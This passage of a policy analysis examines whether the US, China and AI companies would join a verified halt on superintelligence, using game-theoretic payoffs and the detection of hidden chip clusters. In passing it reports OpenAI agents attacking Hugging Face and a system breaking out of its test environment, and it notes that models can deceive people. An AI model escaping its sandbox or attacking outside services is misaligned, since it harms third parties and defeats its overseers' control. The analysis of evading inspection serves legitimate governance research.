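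MIRI's staged plan begins with similar steps, so the two governments have started on arrangements that a halt would need. But Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A government determined to win the race could accept it without giving up anything it needed to win, so it is little evidence that either government would join a halt.

### Companies that want common limits

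Employees of AI companies wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic agreed to admit the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Companies in an assurance game might begin to reassure one another this way, although they give up much less by admitting evaluators than by holding back a model.

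In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed what he called a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more advanced successors. According to Common Dreams (2026), developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. They would also assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, meet mandatory safety thresholds and submit to independent tests. The government could block unsafe models.

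If a wait of that length were the only delay between models, developers could release four to six generations a year. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted the case-by-case tests, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

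Amodei's essay is unusually clear about his preferences, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The word "undesirable" implies that he would not want a joint halt even if he expected others to comply. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The first is a fear of being overtaken (a low S), while the other two suggest that he expects winning to go well. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

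His estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe makes this ranking less surprising. In the worked example where a halt is worth 60, a state prefers halting to racing alone only if the risk is above 20%, which is within his range. Someone with his beliefs could therefore prefer a slower race to both a faster race and a halt.

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, is worded more in terms of assurance. It would set industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise them as safeguards improve, according to Anews. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

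OpenAI suggested comparing models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity takes little computing power to measure. But training on tasks such as programming can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity would miss some dangerous progress.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They would choose a halt over a superintelligence that nobody controls, but they did not say they would choose one over a superintelligence that OpenAI controls, so other companies could make the same commitment without giving up the race.

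The companies' own pauses are better evidence, because the companies gave something up before any rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it went further and paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended riskier training environments for several weeks, and in November Amodei said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

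These were real sacrifices, but they don't show that either company would rather halt than win the race. Even a company that would rather win has reasons to repair a system that breaks out of its test environment. The delays were also short. Six weeks is about a fifth of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates the United States has over China, and OpenAI could keep working while Anthropic waited.

OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. Of all the public statements, this is the closest to "we would slow down if others did". But the statement also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company wants rules because it would race without them. Either way, the companies would benefit from an enforceable limit. If enforcement were weak, though, a company in a prisoner's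 dilemma would be more likely to break the limit than one willing to slow down if others did.

Critics look to the companies' lobbying for evidence of what they want. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay, but said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock concluded that the company wants to race with as little oversight as possible. The evidence doesn't settle this, since a company might support a weak bill because it thought a strong one would fail. Bullock also proposed that somebody turn Amodei's essay into a bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which would be a good test. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar already have a bill to ban superintelligence, but Amodei has a reason to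 oppose it because he rejects a pause.

Meta's position is also unclear. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". If he believes that winning the race leads to a loss of control, he should prefer a halt over racing alone. But he also called for technology that gives people more autonomy, and Meta could believe it was meeting that aim while continuing to build more capable models.

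### Other governments

At the UN in September, many governments asked for more control over AI than the US government would accept. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for its "responsible pacing". The French and Finnish presidents also wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

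Most of these countries can't realistically race alone because they have no frontier developer that could reach superintelligence first. They give up little by preferring a halt to victory, and there is no strong reason to doubt that they mean it, but their support doesn't show what they would prefer if they had a chance of winning. Besides declarations, Aguirre wanted every country to license AI developers, halt work on recursive self-improvement and exclude from its market any company that failed to meet basic safety requirements. A government that excluded American models would lose services and possibly trade with the United States, so excluding them would show how seriously it took the danger.

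In a March paper for the British institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) called binding agreements close to impossible. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it wants to, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Smaller powers might push for stricter rules, but many fear losing access to the technology, and the UN can't overrule the states that control it.

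The argument against American participation works only if domestic regulation is a good substitute for an agreement. In an assurance game it isn't, because an American law can't assure Washington that China has stopped. If the US government sees no use for a treaty, it either considers the danger small or wants to win the race. The obstacle for China is inspection. Beijing may sincerely want a halt and still refuse to show a rival its most valuable models, so its refusal wouldn't prove that it planned to cheat.

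Wilkinson and colleagues expect the deadlock to end only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was a mild test of this idea. It was followed by company pauses, a warning from a UN-backed scientific panel and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but not by a binding limit on AI development. The response was much stronger on reporting accidents than on slowing the development that causes them. However, a few months may be too short to judge, and the attack didn't do the kind of damage Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind.

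### Signals a rival could believe

Politicians and executives speak to several audiences at once. A president who would accept a halt may talk about winning to please voters or to get better terms from the other side, while one who wants to win may praise restraint in the hope that a rival will slow down. Rivals should therefore treat either kind of statement as only weak evidence of what a leader wants.

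A government can estimate how much a rival's words or actions should change its beliefs by comparing how likely each kind of rival is to say or do the same thing. In this example, the government starts out 40% confident that its rival would rather halt than win. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is calculated with Bayes' rule.

| What the rival does | Chance if it prefers a halt | Chance if it prefers to win | Belief afterwards that it prefers a halt |
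|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for human control of AI | 90% | 75% | 44% |
| Says it must stay ahead | 60% | 85% | 32% |
| Opens a major data centre to inspectors | 50% | 5% | 87% |
| Refuses to open it | 50% | 95% | 26% |

If only a rival that prefers a halt would comply with one, the speech about human control would leave the government less than 50% confident that the rival would comply. The open data centre would make it at least 80% confident. Refusing to open a data centre is much weaker evidence of what a rival wants than agreeing to, because a rival that wants a halt may also have secrets to protect.

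By Kydd's reasoning, the most informative first steps are those with intermediate stakes. Promising human involvement in military decisions risks too little, and stopping all training alone may risk too much. The United States could pass a law that slowed its own developers for six months and would lapse unless China matched it, much as Kokotajlo now recommends. China could let American observers watch a large training run without giving them the model. Either government could also use the new channel to report an embarrassing incident before journalists found it, which would risk less but would show that the channel was for more than publicity.

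Companies could send similar signals. A company that had finished a stronger model could offer to keep it off the market and stop using it for its own research as long as named competitors did the same. It could also lobby for a law that would cost it money, and publish the draft it supported.

None of these signals would be perfect. A government with a secret project could open its best-known data centre and lose very little, in which case the 5% in the table would be far too low. A leader's assurance may also not outlast their time in office. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "As long as you and I are in charge". A rival planning a halt that might last for decades would learn more from a law that Trump's successor would have to repeal in public than from that assurance.

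## How much verification would make restraint safe

A government that can inspect its rival's data centres learns something about the rival's intentions. Inspections also reduce what the rival can expect to gain by cheating. This may matter more, because a state that would rather win the race may still comply with a halt if it expects to be caught.

### What detection does to the payoffs

Suppose one state cheats on a halt and the other catches it in time with probability d, where "in time" means before the cheater has gained a lead that matters. Both then race, so each gets P. If nobody catches the cheater, it gets T and its victim gets S, as before. On average, cheating is now worth

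T′ = dP + (1 − d)T,

and being cheated is worth

S′ = dP + (1 − d)S.

The cheater gains less than before and the victim loses less. With these values in place of T and S, the required confidence becomes

c* = (1 − d)(P − S) / [(1 − d)(P − S) + (R − T) + d(T − P)].

The table applies this to the two governments from the worked example in the discussion of formal models. The worried government has R = 60, T = 40, P = −25 and S = −65. The sceptical government has R = 60, T = 80, P = 6.25 and S = −55.

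| Chance of catching a cheater in time | Required confidence, worried government | Required confidence, sceptical government |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No confidence is enough |
| 25% | 45% | No confidence is enough |
| 50% | 28% | 64% |
| 80% | 10% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 12% |

The sceptical government starts out in a prisoner's dilemma, but no longer faces one once the chance of detecting cheating, d, exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 20/73.75, or about 27%. So a plan doesn't have to assume that states already prefer restraint to victory, provided that detection is fast and the response is certain. Detection changes the incentives only because the honest state responds by ending its own restraint.

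The more a government values racing alone, the higher d must be. If the sceptical government valued it at 200 instead of 80, d would have to exceed 72%. Detection also can't push the value of cheating below P, so no inspection will persuade a government to halt if it prefers an open race.

The chance of detecting a secret project in time depends heavily on how long the project takes. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10% chance of uncovering it in any given month. They have a 92% chance of finding a two-year project before it finishes, but only 47% for a six-month project and 27% for a three-month one. If the honest state needs three months to restart its own programme, it has to discover the six-month project in the first three months, so the chance of catching it in time falls from 47% to 27%.

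Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of repeated games, in which even fairly impatient players can cooperate if they notice and punish defection quickly. They also point out that states have demanded very different amounts of verification in the past. Governments took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first wanted a way to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them (in the notation used here, they thought S was close to P). A government that believes a secret superintelligence project could defeat it will want much stricter verification.

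### What inspectors could use now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four claims that inspectors have to check under a rule on large-scale AI: that data centres did the work their owners declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips was left undeclared. A sensible cheater will target whichever claim is hardest to check, so d is roughly the chance of detection on that claim.

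They describe six layers of verification that could support one another. The table combines their account with estimates of readiness from Harack and colleagues and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What a chip has run, from records it keeps itself | Basic versions exist; secure ones need at least two years, plus time to replace old chips |
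| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | From several months to about three years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computation | Needs more research and a trusted computer cluster for the checks |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Now |
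| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and recruitment | Now |

Estimates of the time needed for devices outside the chips differ a lot. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused work, since they can use older, simpler chips that both sides can check. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. The shorter figure looks like a best case. Harack and colleagues themselves say that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

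Newer work hasn't solved the verification problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Governments could already use power monitoring, trade data and physical inspection. The tools a treaty most needs are still in development, including chips that measure their own computation, proof of what a developer trained, and off-switches in the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the records showed a violation.

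Until better verification tools exist, governments can partly compensate by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This is politically harder than remote monitoring, but it requires no new technology.

The nuclear record suggests that cheaters would avoid the inspected sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive international safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Several states worked at secret facilities instead, and in at least one case intelligence agencies discovered this before the IAEA did.

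A secret AI project would probably follow the same pattern, and this limits what six layers can add. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a cheater, together they would catch 88% of violations at a declared site. A hidden site built from unregistered chips has no monitoring devices, so only whistleblowers, interviews and spies remain, and the figure falls to 66%. It would be lower if one competent security service could defeat all three.

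### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. MIRI's draft would leave at most sixteen H100s outside monitored sites, and at half speed they would perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second together. They would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, and about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which it forbids. The draft's own estimates are half as long, which implies twice the speed per chip, and chips could reach that speed by using less precise arithmetic.

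The next table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming that the chips work together equally well at every size. It includes runs of 10^27 FLOP, the level above which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training. The descriptions of sites with 100 to 10,000 chips draw on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100s | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
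|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 4 years | 4,000 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kW | 8 months | 630 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 63 years | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 6 years | Cooling towers at an oddly small building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | 8 months | A very large data centre |

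Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. In one test they cite, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least 1 MW, but a 100 kW site would be lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

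The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that hid its cluster would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult but impossible to rule out completely.

Inspectors can also count chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s and one government had them all, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. That is an upper limit, since the missing chips probably have many owners. But tracing chips to their owners doesn't show where they are,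 and in a separate survey of large data centres, Epoch located only 15% of the total.

New chips are much easier to track because few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and use the search for secret data centres as a supplement. If the tracking works, governments have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on this when it accepts that about 1% of computing power may escape its first audits.

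The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how much compute it would take to build something decisive. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's deliberately cautious limit within weeks, but they would need 63 years to complete a project requiring 10^27 FLOP. So d may be high for a project that needs a huge cluster and low for one that doesn't.

### Better algorithms shrink the target

MIRI's draft assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If they keep improving at that rate, inspectors will have to find ever smaller clusters. The table starts with a dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100s for eight months when the agreement begins. It shows how many H100s the project would need later to get the same result in the same time, if research continues at its usual pace or at a tenth of that pace.

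| Years after signing | H100s needed, usual pace | H100s needed, a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 64,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 52,000 |
| 8 | 15 | 42,000 |

At the usual pace, the project becomes hard to see from a satellite after a little over two years. After eight years it fits under MIRI's 16-chip limit. One discovery as important as the transformer would bring each date forward by almost two years.

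Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 90% of projects that need 100,000 chips, half of those that need 10,000 and a fifth of those that need 1,000. As research reduces the number of chips a project needs, the worried government's required confidence rises from 5% to 28% after about two years and 49% after about four. The sceptical government's rises from 12% to 64%, and then it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that both had good reason to sign would collapse within a presidential term, although neither government had changed its mind about the danger. If research slowed to a tenth of its usual pace, these changes would take about 42 years.

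Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. They regard limits on chip production and on expensive algorithmic experiments as a costly way to gain more time. Preparing defences makes sense for a dangerous tool that people can defend against, but it is less help to those who want a halt because they think nobody could defend against a superintelligence.

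### Can anyone verify a research ban?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher (2026) later listed 28 possible methods in the paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but remained uncertain how easy verification would be.

Tracking hardware would do little to expose small secret research projects. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances bring much of their benefit only at scale. A small secret laboratory could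 therefore have good ideas without knowing which of them would work at scale.

A laboratory might try to test unfamiliar training methods on a large, legal cluster. Scher considers this one of the better places to catch it, because inspectors could require developers to submit their training code and look for such methods. To protect trade secrets, software could do most of the reading and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. This check would be useless if the laboratory also had a large secret cluster.

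A ban would also work partly by discouraging researchers. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The slower column in the last table corresponds to the upper end of that range, if progress slows in proportion to effort. Progress may slow less than that, since the remaining researchers would probably pursue the most promising ideas first.

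He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for finding secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants are much more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 500 people has a 99% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a project of 20.

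AI systems that do research could make the smaller project realistic. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government would then need only chips and a few trusted people, and an AI system is unlikely to defect and reveal the project. Software on monitored chips could check whether anyone was using a model for forbidden research, and few people would object to surveillance of a machine, but hidden chips would have no such check. Whistleblowers are one of the few tools that are ready now, and they would lose much of their value once AI can do most of the research. This is a strong reason to start a halt before then.

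### Leaving in the open

A state that wants to race can openly leave the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for catching secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones. The other side finds out at once, and the result is an open race. In the worked example, an open race is worth only 6.25 to the sceptical government, because it expects to win half of the races that don't end in catastrophe. If it expected to win 95% of them, an open race would be worth about 64, more than the 60 it gets from the halt, so it would leave even if detection were perfect.

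Inspectors can't prevent this, but limits on the chips each side keeps, like the reserves in Plan A, make it less likely. Verification then has to cover both what a state's chips are doing now and how many of them it could switch to training.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Governments also use AI for intelligence and military work, and an inspector who can see what every chip is doing may see that work too. Harack and colleagues describe a possible way to prevent this. As the chips work, hardware produces short codes called cryptographic commitments, which identify the data without revealing them. Later, the owner takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. A computer there checks that the data match the codes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

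Parts of this already exist. Many new AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on each other's data without seeing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this kind of exchange. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but nobody designed it to withstand an attack by the United States or China. Governments with real secrets would have to wait a few years for something better or accept some exposure.

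Suppose an honest state loses secrets worth 10 to inspections, while a cheater shows inspectors only what it wants them to see and loses nothing. If d is 50%, the sceptical government's required confidence rises from 64% to 86%. Inspectors would have to raise d to about 65% just to offset this loss. More intrusive inspections are therefore not always better, and cheap methods that don't expose secrets, such as tracking new chips from the factory, should probably come first.

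### Catching a cheater and doing nothing

In the model, the honest state always responds, but a real government might not if the evidence is ambiguous, the accused state is an important trading partner, or leaders do not want to admit that the agreement has failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, and Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

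The effective value of d is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. If inspectors catch 80% of cheaters in time but the other side acts on only 30% of those cases, d is 24%. That is below the 27% that the sceptical government needs, so even a very good inspection system would achieve almost nothing for this government.

Responding to every suspicion could end the halt over a false alarm. If that happened 30% of the time, mutual restraint would be worth about 44 to the sceptical government instead of 60, and d would have to exceed 49% before the government preferred the halt to cheating. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then demand that the owner switch off the suspect chips for a time or face partial penalties. These steps reduce the risk that an honest mistake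 ends the agreement, but they also give a real cheater more time. With the 10% monthly chance of discovery used earlier, two months of clarifications would cut the chance of stopping a six-month project from 47% to 34%.

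## From one country's halt to a global one: routes and precedents

Inspections and penalties only work between states that already have an agreement, so some government has to go first and others have to follow. The plans differ a lot on where to start. ControlAI would start with national laws, MIRI with a deal between the United States and China, and the hardwired pause with the factories that make chips. A coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with some wealth or influence but no leading AI developer, could also go first, with the United States and China joining later.

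| Route | Who moves first | What it costs them | Why others might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law first | Any country, but above all the United States | For the United States, its lead; for most others, very little | Reassurance, example, export controls |
| US–China deal first | Both powers together | The American lead, China's hope of overtaking, and some secrets on both sides | The two could cut outsiders off from chips and AI services |
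| Chip supply first | The United States and a few suppliers, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea | Sales, and probably Chinese retaliation | Nobody else can make the chips |
| Middle powers first | Countries such as Britain, Canada, Finland and Norway | Access to American AI, and possibly trade | Access to their markets, and public pressure |

### What six months would buy

A national ban requires little sacrifice from most countries and achieves little, because they have no frontier developer to stop. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company could move its frontier development to California. The national route therefore depends mostly on the United States.

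In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. ChinaTalk later estimated that China was six to seven months behind, so the first figure has hardly changed. Donald Trump was vaguer, saying in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

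If American developers paused, a Chinese company that caught up would only have matched the models at which they stopped, and would still have to build superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is a year away for American developers and China is six months behind. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, they would get there in 18 months, and the American pause would have delayed superintelligence by six months. If they worked at half that speed, because they had fewer chips and no new American models to learn from, they would need three years, and the delay would be two years. China's speed without the Americans therefore matters more than how far behind it is now, and nobody has been able to observe that speed.

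The United States would also keep its data centres during a pause. If its intelligence agencies followed Chinese progress closely, it could start training again when China caught up, having lost its lead in models but not in chips. Because the United States could resume in this way, a short pause is less dangerous than its critics suggest, but also less impressive to Beijing.

The estimate of a couple of years is harder to update because it depends on what Washington and Beijing do about other countries. A developer in a third country might need only that long if the country could still buy chips and download open models. If the two powers also cut off the supply of chips, that developer might need much longer. This is why MIRI's researchers can estimate two years here and many years for outsiders with few chips under their full agreement.

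### What a pause tells a rival

A pause is evidence of good intentions only if a state that wanted to win the race would be reluctant to pause too. Its reluctance depends on how much pausing would reduce its chance of winning. In the following example, the leader is six months ahead and has an 80% chance of winning. Its odds of winning double with every three months of lead it gains and halve with every three months it loses.

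| Length of pause | Leader's chance of winning if it pauses alone (80% without a pause) | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses alone (20% without a pause) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 11% |
| 6 months | 50% | 6% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% |

A leader that pauses for six months gives up 30 percentage points, while a laggard gives up 14. The leader's pause is therefore stronger evidence of what it wants, provided it lasts long enough to use up much of the lead. A shorter pause is weaker evidence because a leader could stop for a few weeks just to repair its security, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

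A country that is behind has less to give up by pausing, since it would probably have lost the race anyway. Beijing could also announce a pause when Chinese companies simply lacked the chips for the next training run. It could send a stronger signal by giving up some of its ability to catch up, for example by agreeing to limit the output of its new chip factories and letting inspectors count the chips they produce.

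However, a pause that reassures the laggard also tempts it to carry on, because its chance of winning rises while the leader waits, from 20% to 50% in the example. The leader can reduce this temptation by saying in advance when it will resume and what the laggard must do to prevent that.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most serious attempt so far to begin with American law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

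The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that could match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI as well. By the time they introduced the bill, they described the ban as covering AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

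The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. After that, developers would have to submit plans before they began and get approval before deployment. The bill also prohibits "precursor" abilities, which according to Roll Call include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. Today's models can already deceive people, so the effect of that rule would depend largely on how the department applied it.

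People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports.

A treaty clause would have the new department work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The United States would also adopt a policy of using allied coordination and export controls to prevent its development anywhere. But as the sponsors describe it, the American pause would end when the department was ready, whether or not China had stopped, so China would gain nothing by pausing too. The permanent ban on superintelligence wouldn't depend on China either. If Congress and the president took more than six or seven months to set up the department, Chinese developers could catch up.

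An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres and give other governments a stronger incentive to act. It would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws against AI's dangers. A country could regain access by passing such laws, although China might decide to rely on its own chips instead.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what China would do.

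When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of AI companies supported it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. In November, Democrats won both chambers. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

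The bill's chances have improved only slightly. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models. Not all Democrats who worry about AI want a ban, either. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a much smaller step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Unless something changes Trump's mind, the earliest realistic date for such a law is 2029, under another president. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests a more modest use for the bill, as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

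### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. It gave up little that its generals valued, because biological weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the country could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Stopping was therefore a reasonable choice even if the Soviet Union carried on.

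Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty also cover chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, Moscow expanded a secret programme that came to employ around 40,000 people, many of them in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies underestimated the programme about tenfold until its scientists began to defect in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, later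 said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union still wanted them. Most governments signed sincerely because they had little use for them. Superintelligence would be far more attractive, so a country that bans it should expect more rivals to behave as the Soviet Union did. A secret AI project would at least need chips, which inspectors can count, whereas Soviet scientists could grow anthrax in equipment much like an ordinary vaccine factory's.

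### Spray cans: a first move that paid for itself

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. CFCs stayed legal in refrigeration, foams and solvents, where they were harder to replace.

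Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but example alone was not enough to get the main competitors to follow. The European Community, whose companies competed with the Americans, only capped its production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. World production fell for a few years and then rose back towards its old peak as other uses grew.

The Montreal Protocol came nine years after the American ban. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits. The parties agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

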